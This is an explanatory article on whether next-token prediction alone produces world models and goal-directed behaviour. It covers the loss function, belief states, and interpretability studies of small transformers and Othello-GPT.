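# Can Next-Token Prediction Produce Goal-Directed Behaviour Without Explicitly Trained World Models?

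## What next-token prediction is and what is claimed for it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, given the words before it. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which use many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers first train these models only to predict the next word, using trillions of words of existing writing. Systems built on the resulting models can follow a story, write software and carry out tasks with many steps. Researchers disagree about how much of that ability next-word prediction can produce by itself, and how much depends on later training or on a separately trained model of how the world behaves.

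Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note that English tokens mostly match whole words, while the twelve words of one German title by Einstein break into 27 tokens. In their simplified illustration, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

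### How the training works

Training needs a measure of error, which engineers call the loss. At each position in a document, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next:

loss = −log₂ p(true token)

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gives the true token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. Each halving of that probability adds 1 bit, so the loss is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 2 bits at 0.25, and about 6.6 bits at 0.01. The training program averages these losses over a batch of text, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this on new text.

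The losses across a document add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole document. A low total therefore requires good predictions throughout, including where the right word depends on something many pages back. The total is also roughly the number of bits a compression program would need to store the document using the model, which is why some researchers describe language-model training as compression.

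During training, the model always receives the true preceding text and never its own earlier output, which matters a great deal for questions about goals. Suppose the model puts most of its probability on "the" where the original document has "all". The training program computes the loss on "all" and uses "So long and thanks for all" as the context for the next prediction. Jurafsky and Martin give the standard name for this, teacher forcing. They compare training to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon used in 1951 to measure how much information English carries. The player guesses the next letter of a hidden passage, learns the right answer, and continues from there. When people use the model to write, however, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next.

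This first stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further in stages known together as post-training, of which Jurafsky and Martin describe three. Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict tokens, but on a collection of instructions and good responses. Preference alignment shows the model a preferred and a rejected response to the same instruction and trains it to produce the preferred one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems with checkable answers improves multi-step reasoning. By the end, developers are rewarding whole answers and completed tasks, so a chatbot that works persistently towards a result is poor evidence about what prediction alone can do. Base models are much better evidence, although few members of the public use them.

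### Three senses of "world model"

Much of the disagreement is about whether prediction gives a network a "world model", a phrase with several meanings. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the phrase lacks a precise definition. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Three senses of the phrase matter here.

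In the weakest sense, a world model is a record of the current state of a situation, such as where the pieces are on a board, who is in the room or what the writer feels. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) base their definition on this sense and deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work.

A stronger sense of "world model" adds a rule for how actions change the state. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. In reinforcement learning notation, the rule is p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the chosen action.

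The strongest sense is a causal model, which can predict what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, explains the difference using the computer scientist Jacob Andreas's scale of solar system models. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. These examples match the three senses only loosely, since an orrery takes no account of anyone's actions, but the order of difficulty is the same.

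A system could have a record of the state without a rule for changing it, as the board game Othello illustrates. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a newly placed disc flips every line of enemy discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour. A program that received a photograph of the board after each turn and listed the colour on every square would have a perfect record. But it could not work out what the board would look like if Black played in a particular corner, because it has no rule for flipping discs.

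Unless it has memorised that particular game, a program that receives only the list of moves must work out which discs each move flipped, so it must apply some form of the flipping rule internally. This does not establish whether it can also apply the rule to moves that have not yet been made and compare their outcomes, as planning would require. A causal model of Othello would go further and cover changes to the rules, such as discs flipping only along diagonals.

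A system can predict well without having the strongest kind of model. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) notes that Johannes Kepler's laws accurately predicted the positions of the planets decades before Isaac Newton found the law of gravitation that explains why they work. Kepler's laws worked for planets, while Newton's also covered cannonballs, tides and satellite launches.

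In work on agents, "world model" usually means a rule for how the world changes. "State tracking" is a clearer name for keeping a record of the world's current state.

### By-product or design

Engineers can also build a world model on purpose. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) split an agent into two parts. They trained a large network, without rewards, to compress what the agent observed and predict how its environment would develop. They then trained a much smaller controller that used the large network to choose actions. As Li and colleagues remark, it is clear where the world model is in such a system and how it got there, since the designers decided both. No part of a language model is designed to be a world model, so if one exists, it arose because it helped predict text, and researchers have to search for it.

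The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. Zhu considers a log in which a task comes first and observations and actions then alternate. Ordinary next-token prediction on that log uses a single loss to train both a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a rule for predicting what each action brings about. The policy is learned from predicting action tokens, and the other rule from predicting observation tokens. Web text rarely has this structure, but it contains a huge number of accounts of what people did and what happened next. Zhu cautions that a model that produces plausible sequences does not necessarily represent the effects of actions accurately, especially after unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

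Li and colleagues note that, by their definition, even a network trained explicitly to predict an environment, like Ha and Schmidhuber's, need not contain a world model, because it may have no internal state that an outsider can read in a simple way.

Researchers widely agree that having a world model is valuable. According to Quanta Magazine, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, three of the field's most prominent researchers, all believe that world models are essential. Researchers disagree about where a world model can come from. Mitchell reports that LeCun says systems trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence.

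### Probes and interventions

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a network has a model, or what sort. Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking it up in a stored table of move sequences. The program never makes a mistake, but calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. In a larger game, the table would not cover every sequence, and the program would fail on the first one missing from it. Much of the evidence about language models therefore comes from examining the networks' internals.

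The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to recover a fact from a network's activations. These are the numbers that each layer produces as the network processes a text. A researcher records the activations at thousands of moments and labels each moment with the fact, such as whether a certain Othello square is black. If the trained probe succeeds on new games, the activations contain the information in an accessible form. The probe has to be simple, usually a weighted sum, because a powerful one could reconstruct the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues also require that an equally simple probe fail on the raw input. The control is needed because plain counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of relations such as gender and the pairing of countries with capitals, so finding that map inside a network may not show that the network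 learned it.

A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. To test this, researchers alter the activations so that the probe reads white where it had read black, then let the network finish its computation. If the network then predicts moves that are legal on the altered board, the information affects its predictions. If the predictions stay the same, the network may not be using the information.

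In an early case from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a very small network to predict the next character of unlabelled Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron whose activity indicated whether the reviewer was pleased, as reliably as the best sentiment detectors of the day. Li and colleagues treat the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind, but note that a later paper questioned how much it contributes to the prediction.

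### Sutskever's argument

That neuron impressed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, who has made the best-known case that prediction leads to understanding. He made it in March 2023 in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), records the conversation in full. Sutskever argued that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that only learns statistical correlations in text must, if it learns them well enough, represent the process that produced the text, including people, their motives and their situations. In his account, this representation becomes sharper as the network's predictions become more accurate.

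His example was a detective novel in which the detective announces the criminal's name on the last page. Predicting the name well, as the next word, requires having followed the clues. He also pointed out that networks trained only on text could still rank red as closer to orange than to blue, because visual facts gradually appear in writing.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year, Sutskever made a stronger claim, that predicting the next token well means understanding the "underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that because people's thoughts, feelings and ideas cause what they write, a good enough predictor could deduce them, and could then estimate what an imaginary person of far greater ability would do. This matters for goals because a system that can work out how a capable person would behave is close to one that can behave that way.

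AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the related example of a doctor who writes that a patient with a cough went on to develop a fever. The doctor only has to record what happened, while a model has the harder job of predicting the fever from the words before it. Past a certain level of accuracy, the model needs something like a theory of the disease. The writers' skill therefore doesn't obviously limit how much skill predicting their text can require.

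Both examples show that understanding would help a model predict text, but they are weaker evidence that training will produce that understanding. Take a novel of 100,000 tokens with five equally likely suspects. A model that has no idea who did it incurs a loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, at the single token where the name appears. Averaged over the book, that is 0.000023 bits per token, so working out the culprit would reduce the loss far less than learning grammar and stock phrases. The model could also predict the name without following the clues, since it may have met the plot in a review or learned that crime writers tend to choose the least likely suspect. Sutskever's argument depends heavily on the model predicting "well enough", and how well it must predict is a question for experiments. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, taken shortly before Sutskever spoke, language researchers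 split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Sutskever told Huang that the first stage of training teaches the network about the world without specifying what anyone wants from it, so he did not claim that prediction determines how a model will behave. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), the company's account of the talk, also reports that he described a second stage, in which developers communicate their wishes, including guardrails.

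In a later interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he still described the training text as the whole world as people project it onto text, but he now thought the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He also compared models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He expected a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours to have the better career. The comparison was aimed mainly at reinforcement learning on narrow tasks. Patel suggested that pre-training might itself resemble 10,000 hours of practice gained without extra effort. Sutskever replied that he did not think pre-training had a human counterpart. He said its strengths were the quantity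 of data and the fact that nobody has to think hard about choosing it, but that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on that data.

All of this is consistent with the 2023 argument, but it makes low loss on familiar kinds of text weaker evidence of sound understanding elsewhere. A network can represent a great deal about the world and still apply that knowledge unreliably in unfamiliar cases.

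In the same interview, Sutskever recalled a patient who lost all emotion through brain damage. The patient remained articulate and good at puzzles but needed hours to decide which socks to wear. He thought emotion serves as a value function, which in reinforcement learning is a running estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. Patel asked whether a model might get a value function implicitly from pre-training. Sutskever thought this was possible but not obvious.

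### Two kinds of implicit incentive

A training procedure can push a model towards behaviour that is not part of its stated objective. These implicit incentives come in two kinds, which are often confused in arguments about prediction and goals. For example, a forecaster of share prices whose published forecasts move the market can improve its record either by learning more about companies or by publishing self-fulfilling forecasts.

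Next-token prediction constantly pushes a model to acquire skills that lower the loss, and learning more about companies is one example. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander describes Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires counting the characters in the line. The researchers found that Claude represents these counts along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by an operation that amounts to rotating the curves. The loss function does not specify counting or helices. Alexander compares this to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction without making people think about either while they do arithmetic. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a simple objective produces a simple mechanism, but it doesn't help identify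 which mechanisms a given model has. That requires probes and interventions.

Forecasters can face pressure to change what they are predicting, for example by publishing self-fulfilling forecasts. If a language model could steer the text on which the training program scores it, it could reach a low loss by turning every document into endless repetition, where each token is almost certain. Teacher forcing prevents this because the true next tokens are all in the document before the model processes the first one, and the model's outputs cannot change them. A weight change that made the model tend to steer text would lower the loss only if it also happened to improve predictions of a fixed text. This protection depends on the training procedure, so when developers train a model on text that its own outputs have influenced, or reward it for results, they have to check again whether training favours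 steering.

### The claim in four steps

The full claim, that predicting text can by itself produce a system that pursues goals, has four steps:

1. Accurate prediction requires knowledge of hidden state, meaning facts that shape the text without appearing in it, such as the identity of the murderer or the position of the discs. Where the text leaves such facts uncertain, the most a predictor can have is a probability for each possibility, which theorists call a belief state.
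2. Training finds that knowledge, when it could have settled for memorised passages and rough shortcuts that score nearly as well.
3. The model uses the knowledge to plan, by representing something that lies further ahead and shaping the text so as to reach it.
4. The planning serves a goal, so that the model's behaviour keeps bringing about the same outcome when circumstances change.

Sutskever uses his detective novel example to argue for the first step, and he treats the second as following almost automatically. The tic-tac-toe table shows that prediction can be perfect without any model of the game, at least when the game is small enough to store. The Othello program with the photographs has the knowledge but no means of planning with it. The fourth step raises a separate difficulty, because much of what people write describes someone pursuing a goal. A model that continues a story about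 a burglar has to produce a sensible next move for the burglar, and it could do that well without having a goal of its own.

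## What accurate prediction requires a model to know about hidden state

A model's average loss is the sum of a part that no model can avoid and a part that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The argument that accurate prediction requires knowledge of hidden state starts from this fact.

### Why only the true probabilities minimise the loss

Suppose that after some context the next token is x with true probability q(x), meaning how often x would follow that context in an endless supply of text from the same source. The model gives x a probability of p(x). Its average loss is then

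−Σ q(x) log₂ p(x) = −Σ q(x) log₂ q(x) + Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

where each sum runs over all tokens. On the right-hand side, the expression before the plus sign is the entropy of the source, the uncertainty that remains however good the model is. The expression after it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits the model loses because its probabilities are wrong. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree on every token. This follows from the fact that the natural logarithm of a number z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1.

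A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits per toss, which is the lowest average loss a model can achieve when predicting it. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit, and an overconfident model that gives heads 0.9 has an average loss of 0.94 bits.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, add up the expected prediction loss over every position in a training sequence. The total reaches its minimum only if the model has the true probabilities after every context. If the statistics of the source don't change over time, the entropy of the next token can only fall or stay level as the context grows, so a well-trained model's predictions should become more certain later in the sequence. They argue that this explains much of in-context learning, the ability of language models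 to learn a new task from the prompt.

The result covers only contexts that the source can produce, because predictions after any other context don't affect the loss. Developers also can't calculate how much of a model's loss is avoidable, because they observe only the total loss and nobody knows the exact entropy of written English.

### Belief states and the Zero-One-Random process

The easiest way to see what the true probabilities depend on is to work through a small source by hand. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses one called Zero-One-Random, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer who starts reading at an arbitrary point sees only the bits and has to infer the state from them.

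A process like this, which moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move, is a hidden Markov model. The observer's belief state is a list η of probabilities, one for each hidden state. For each token x, a table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. When x arrives, the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator weights each state by how well it explains the token. The denominator is the probability the observer had given to x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.

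The observer of Zero-One-Random starts with a probability of 1/3 on each state. If the first token is a 1, the source was either at the fixed 1, which always produces a 1 (weight 1/3), or at the random bit, which produces a 1 half the time (weight 1/6). Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights become 2/3 and 1/3. The source has since moved on by one state, so the observer puts 2/3 on a random bit coming next and 1/3 on the fixed 0. If a 0 then arrives, the two possibilities have equal weight, so the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

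| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both "10" and "01", but the probabilities for the token after that differ. After "01", the source must emit its random bit next, so the following token must be 0. After "10", the token after next is 0 a quarter of the time.

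A model that keeps only its 50/50 forecast can't distinguish the history "10" from "01". If the next token is 0, the token after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The model loses one bit on that later token, while an observer with the belief state loses nothing. Training on the next token alone can therefore favour keeping information that the next token doesn't need, because it reduces the loss on later tokens.

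A model that ignores the state of Zero-One-Random has an average loss of 1 bit per token, because 0s and 1s are equally common. Using only the last token lowers the average to 0.92 bits, and using the last two lowers it to 0.67. Three tokens always determine the state, after which only the random bit is unpredictable, so the long-run average is 1/3 of a bit. The excess over 1/3 at the first three positions adds up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the information needed to identify one of three states.

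Since three tokens suffice, a stored table of the six possible three-token contexts would also predict this source perfectly. No such table can perfectly predict some other sources. Riechers and colleagues discuss a source that always emits an even number of 1s between two 0s. After an odd run of 1s, the next token must be another 1, and after an even run it may be either. The run can be any length, so no fixed window of recent tokens is enough, but a predictor needs to keep only one bit, which records whether the run so far is odd or even.

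*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) gives the general theory. It groups together all pasts that imply the same probabilities for the entire future, and calls each group a causal state. One can build the groups in stages, first putting together pasts that give the same probabilities for the next token, then splitting them by their probabilities for the next two tokens, the next three and so on. The pasts "10" and "01" are in the same group at the first stage but in different groups at the second. A predictor must distinguish at least the final groups to keep all the information the past gives about the future.

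### Storing the state or looking it up

The implications for a network depend on its memory. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward only a fixed-size summary, so it can't recover anything the summary leaves out. Most large language models are transformers, whose attention mechanism lets the computation at each position use information from every earlier position in the context.

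Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove that a standard next-token predictor can be perfect even if the vector it uses to make its prediction is not a belief state. In Zero-One-Random, that vector could be identical after "10" and "01", provided the model uses the earlier tokens again when the next one arrives. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, conclude that transformers have no inherent incentive to compress the past into a compact state. To create that incentive, they add a training objective in which the network predicts its own next internal state.

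Mathematically, accurate prediction therefore requires a transformer to be able to work out the relevant facts about the hidden state when a prediction depends on them, but not to keep a running record. A record can still help in practice, because a transformer performs a fixed number of steps per token, which may be too few to reconstruct a long history from scratch. Reusing results from earlier positions also saves computation. Training can encourage this, because it uses the error at a later token to adjust the earlier computations that contributed to the prediction.

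Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this matters by training models without that part of the adjustment. On an artificial task that required intermediate results from earlier positions, these models did little or no better than a program that always answers zero, while ordinary models were nearly perfect. On natural text, the change raised prediction loss only from 3.28 to 3.40 in a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A version that used only the current token had a loss of 5.33. At that size, most of the information that helped with later predictions evidently also helped with the current one. The effect grew with model size, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

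### The Mess3 experiment

Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained transformers hold belief states. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and a corresponding token for each, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token for its current state with probability 0.85 and each other token with probability 0.075, so no token reveals the state with certainty. An observer who initially considers the three states equally likely and sees an A assigns 85% probability to the first state. If the next token is also A, that probability rises to 97%. If it is B, the probabilities become 36% for the first state, 59% for the second and 5% for the third.

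A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token has a fixed rule that moves any point in the triangle towards that token's corner. When the three rules are applied repeatedly, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a figure made of smaller and smaller distorted copies of itself. The researchers could therefore calculate the detailed shape they were looking for before they examined the network.

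The researchers looked in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer carries for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. In this network, the list had 64 numbers. They fitted a linear map from those numbers, taken after the last layer, to the three probabilities that an ideal observer would hold after seeing the same tokens. The mapped points reproduced the fractal.

A map with 64 input dimensions might be flexible enough to produce a fractal from any data, so the researchers ran controls. They shuffled the ideal beliefs among the inputs, so that the target points still formed the fractal but each input was paired with the wrong point. The refitted map then sent every input to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the map on only 20% of the inputs, it placed the other 80% about as accurately. The fractal was absent early in the model's training and grew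 sharper as the loss fell.

These controls make it unlikely that the shape is an artefact, but Mess3 is a weak test of whether the network stores more than it needs to predict the next token. In Mess3, each belief state gives a different next-token forecast, so a network that stored only the forecast would hold the same information as one that stored the belief state. The researchers therefore trained a second network on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process passes through 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast.

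No single layer of the second network represented those beliefs linearly, but a linear map from all the layers together recovered them. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the recovered beliefs, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. This fits the theorem of Hu and colleagues, since the last layer had lost distinctions that the rest of the network retained. The result is somewhat less secure than the one for Mess3, because a map from every layer has several times as many coefficients to fit.

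The mathematics does not require a model to represent the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process perfectly without a linear representation. Ordinary training does produce one, but this is an empirical finding. The linear form is convenient for anyone using probes.

### How attention distorts the calculation

Under Bayes' rule, each new belief depends on the one before, but a transformer processes all the positions of a text in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained single-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream halfway through the layer, after attention had collected information from earlier tokens. They found a fractal there too, but it differed from the one Bayes'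 rule produces.

Attention had computed a sum that starts from equal belief in the three states and adds a separate correction for each token seen so far, as if that token were the only evidence. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, a token n places back counts for (1 − 3x)ⁿ as much as the current one, so with x = 0.15 a token three places back has about a sixth of the weight. The sum leaves out how pieces of evidence interact. By Bayes' rule, another A should barely change the belief of an observer who is already nearly sure of the first state, but the sum adds the same correction whatever the earlier tokens were.

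The second half of the layer, a small network that works on each position separately, then reshapes this fractal into nearly the correct one. The fractal that attention builds is an additive estimate, which a weighted sum over the raw tokens could produce without any trained network. The reshaping is therefore better evidence of something like Bayesian inference.

The same theory correctly predicted that a transformer with one attention unit, or head, would fail when x is above 1/3. In that range, the process is less likely to stay in its current state than to move to a particular one of the other two, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later and for it again after two. The corrections to the model's beliefs therefore have to alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't supply both signs, and the one-head transformer learned an incomplete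 version of the beliefs and predicted worse. A transformer with two heads succeeded by using one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative. These results come from very small networks and one family of processes, but they show how a network's design can limit which beliefs it forms, even when the training objective favours the right ones.

### Optima that a finite network can't reach

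For all but simple text, the full belief state is too large to store. Five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and a belief about which joint state they are in takes 242 numbers. Tracking each process separately takes only 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged five such processes into a single stream of tokens that didn't indicate how many there were. Their transformer used about 11 dimensions, even in versions with more than enough dimensions for the full belief.

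In that case the compact version loses nothing. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the five beliefs, because an observer who suspects that a token is noise has to discount it for all five processes at once. The networks still learned the compact version within hundreds of training steps, although it made their predictions worse, and expanded it only later. When the noise was slight, they kept it until training ended. Training can evidently stop at a compact approximation of the optimal belief if the remaining error is small.

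Computation imposes another limit. A document might give a very long number followed by its two prime factors. The number determines the factors, so the optimal predictor gives them a probability of 1. A network with a fixed number of layers would have to factor the number before predicting the first digit of the factors.

### Distinctions that rarely matter

A model can ignore a fact that is rarely useful, such as the culprit's name in a detective novel, with little effect on its average loss. If the fact saves 1 bit once in every 10,000 tokens, ignoring it raises the average loss by only 0.0001 bits. Similarly, a model whose average loss is 0.01 bits above the minimum could be 100 bits worse than necessary at one token in every 10,000. Low average loss is therefore poor evidence that a model knows any particular fact, especially one that matters only in unusual situations.

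This weakens the argument less when a single mechanism improves many predictions. Keeping track of who has an object helps predict crime fiction, court reports and football commentary. If that skill reduced the loss by 1 bit in every 200 tokens, the average reduction would be 0.005 bits per token, 50 times that from the isolated fact. General skills for following a situation should therefore be easier to learn by prediction than the details of one rare kind of situation.

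Experiments closer to natural language have found that models partly track the hidden state when the signal is weak. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), an existing language model wrote 400,000 short documents while the experimenter nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions at each token. The direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Each token carried only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the state.

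A new model with 110 million parameters then learned to predict these documents. A linear probe of its activations identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process and 12.5% for guessing. The probe captured 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. A probe of a control model, trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, captured 41%. Most of the 49% therefore came from the model recognising the kind of text that had appeared recently, and a smaller part came from its having learned how the hidden state moves.

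Evidence from models trained on real text is more limited. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for the triangles and similar shapes that a belief about a few states would form. Of 13 candidates, five passed a test in which position within the shape predicted upcoming tokens better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also had support from an intervention, and it appeared to separate first-, second- and third-person writing. That candidate passed the prediction test near its corners, where the model would be almost certain, but failed in the interior, where a mixed belief should matter most. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

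### Worlds that the text can't tell apart

A model can learn about hidden state from prediction only where that state changes the statistics of the text. Suppose the random bit in Zero-One-Random comes from a coin on some days and from a die on others, with odd numbers counting as 1. The bits have the same statistics either way, so representing the coin or the die would not improve the model's predictions. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream of tokens. They expect a trained network to represent the states of the smallest one, and those states may leave out much of what produced the text.

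Accurate prediction doesn't always require a model to know what causes what. In a large collection of ships' logs, a falling barometer might regularly come before a storm. Low air pressure might cause both, or falling barometers might somehow cause storms. If the logs record only readings and weather, both explanations can give every log the same probability, so a model could predict the logs perfectly without knowing which is true. The explanations predict different weather when a sailor forces the needle down by hand, so a few accounts of sailors doing that would be enough to tell them apart.

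## Tests of whether trained models track the state of a world

Much of the debate about world models inside language models goes back to an experiment with Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on lists of moves. Each token stood for the square where a player placed a disc, and a game had at most 60 tokens because the four central squares are filled from the start. The tokens were arbitrary labels, so nothing in them indicated that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board.

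The researchers trained one version of the network, which they called Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the random-game version and 5.17% of the time for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain these low error rates. The researchers trained a further network without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

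### Decoding and editing the board

To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Slightly more powerful probes, with two layers, were wrong about 1.7% of squares for the random-game version and 9.4% for the championship version. Two-layer probes were wrong about a quarter of the squares when given an untrained network's activations, which suggests that the lower error depended on what the network had learned and not only on the power of the probe.

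The researchers then changed one disc's colour in the activations and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The network could not have learned the legal moves for those boards from any game record, so it must compute them from something like the contents of the squares.

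In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained with the wrong labels. The network represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, so its representation of a black disc changes every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for the best linear probe for colours and 62% for guessing each square's usual contents at that point in the game. Editing also became simpler, since adding a vector to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, and left 0.10 errors per position. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong variable.

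The result holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Without supervision, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. They also found that the models had learned very similar features.

### Many local rules

Researchers can read the board from the network without knowing how the network updates it. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than a fully correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues had expected the network to work out the board first. Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a few facts about neighbouring squares may be enough to predict the legal moves. Editing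 the network's internal board in these late positions still changed its predictions as intended, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on reverse-engineering the network, gives evidence that the network uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if White has just played A4, and B4 is black and C4 is white, then B4 becomes white. The researchers couldn't exclude a single compact algorithm running alongside these rules, but their best guess was that there wasn't one. A reader replied that such a collection of rules may be close to the best that a network of this design can do.

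There are 960 ways to capture a line of discs on a standard board, counting every playable square, direction and length of line, so a separate rule for each would be a modest number for a network with about 25 million weights. A general flipping rule would also work on a ten-by-ten board, but that would not improve predictions on the training games. Othello-GPT therefore has a record of the state that affects its predictions and some way of updating it, but the updating may work only on the board it was trained on.

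### Causes in games and in text

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked for a different kind of structure, namely which earlier moves made a later move possible. In Othello, a player may be able to play on a square only because an earlier move flipped a certain disc. They tested the championship version of Othello-GPT and a chess network trained on about 2.9 million real games. The test games were made up of random legal moves, so they were very unlike the training games.

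The study used the attention weights in the last layer to estimate how strongly each move influenced each later one. It then tested statistically which moves were independent given the others, and scored how clear-cut the results were. Both networks were more likely to predict a legal move when the score was high. Switching off the attention heads with low scores also did less damage than switching off those with high scores.

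This is suggestive, but some positions may be easier in both respects, and the method assumes that influences between moves are linear. The score measures how definite the inferred structure is, not whether it is correct, though Rohekar and colleagues do show that the structure matches the real dependencies in an example game. In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart use a similar idea to extract causal graphs from existing next-token predictors of event sequences, such as those in vehicle diagnostics.

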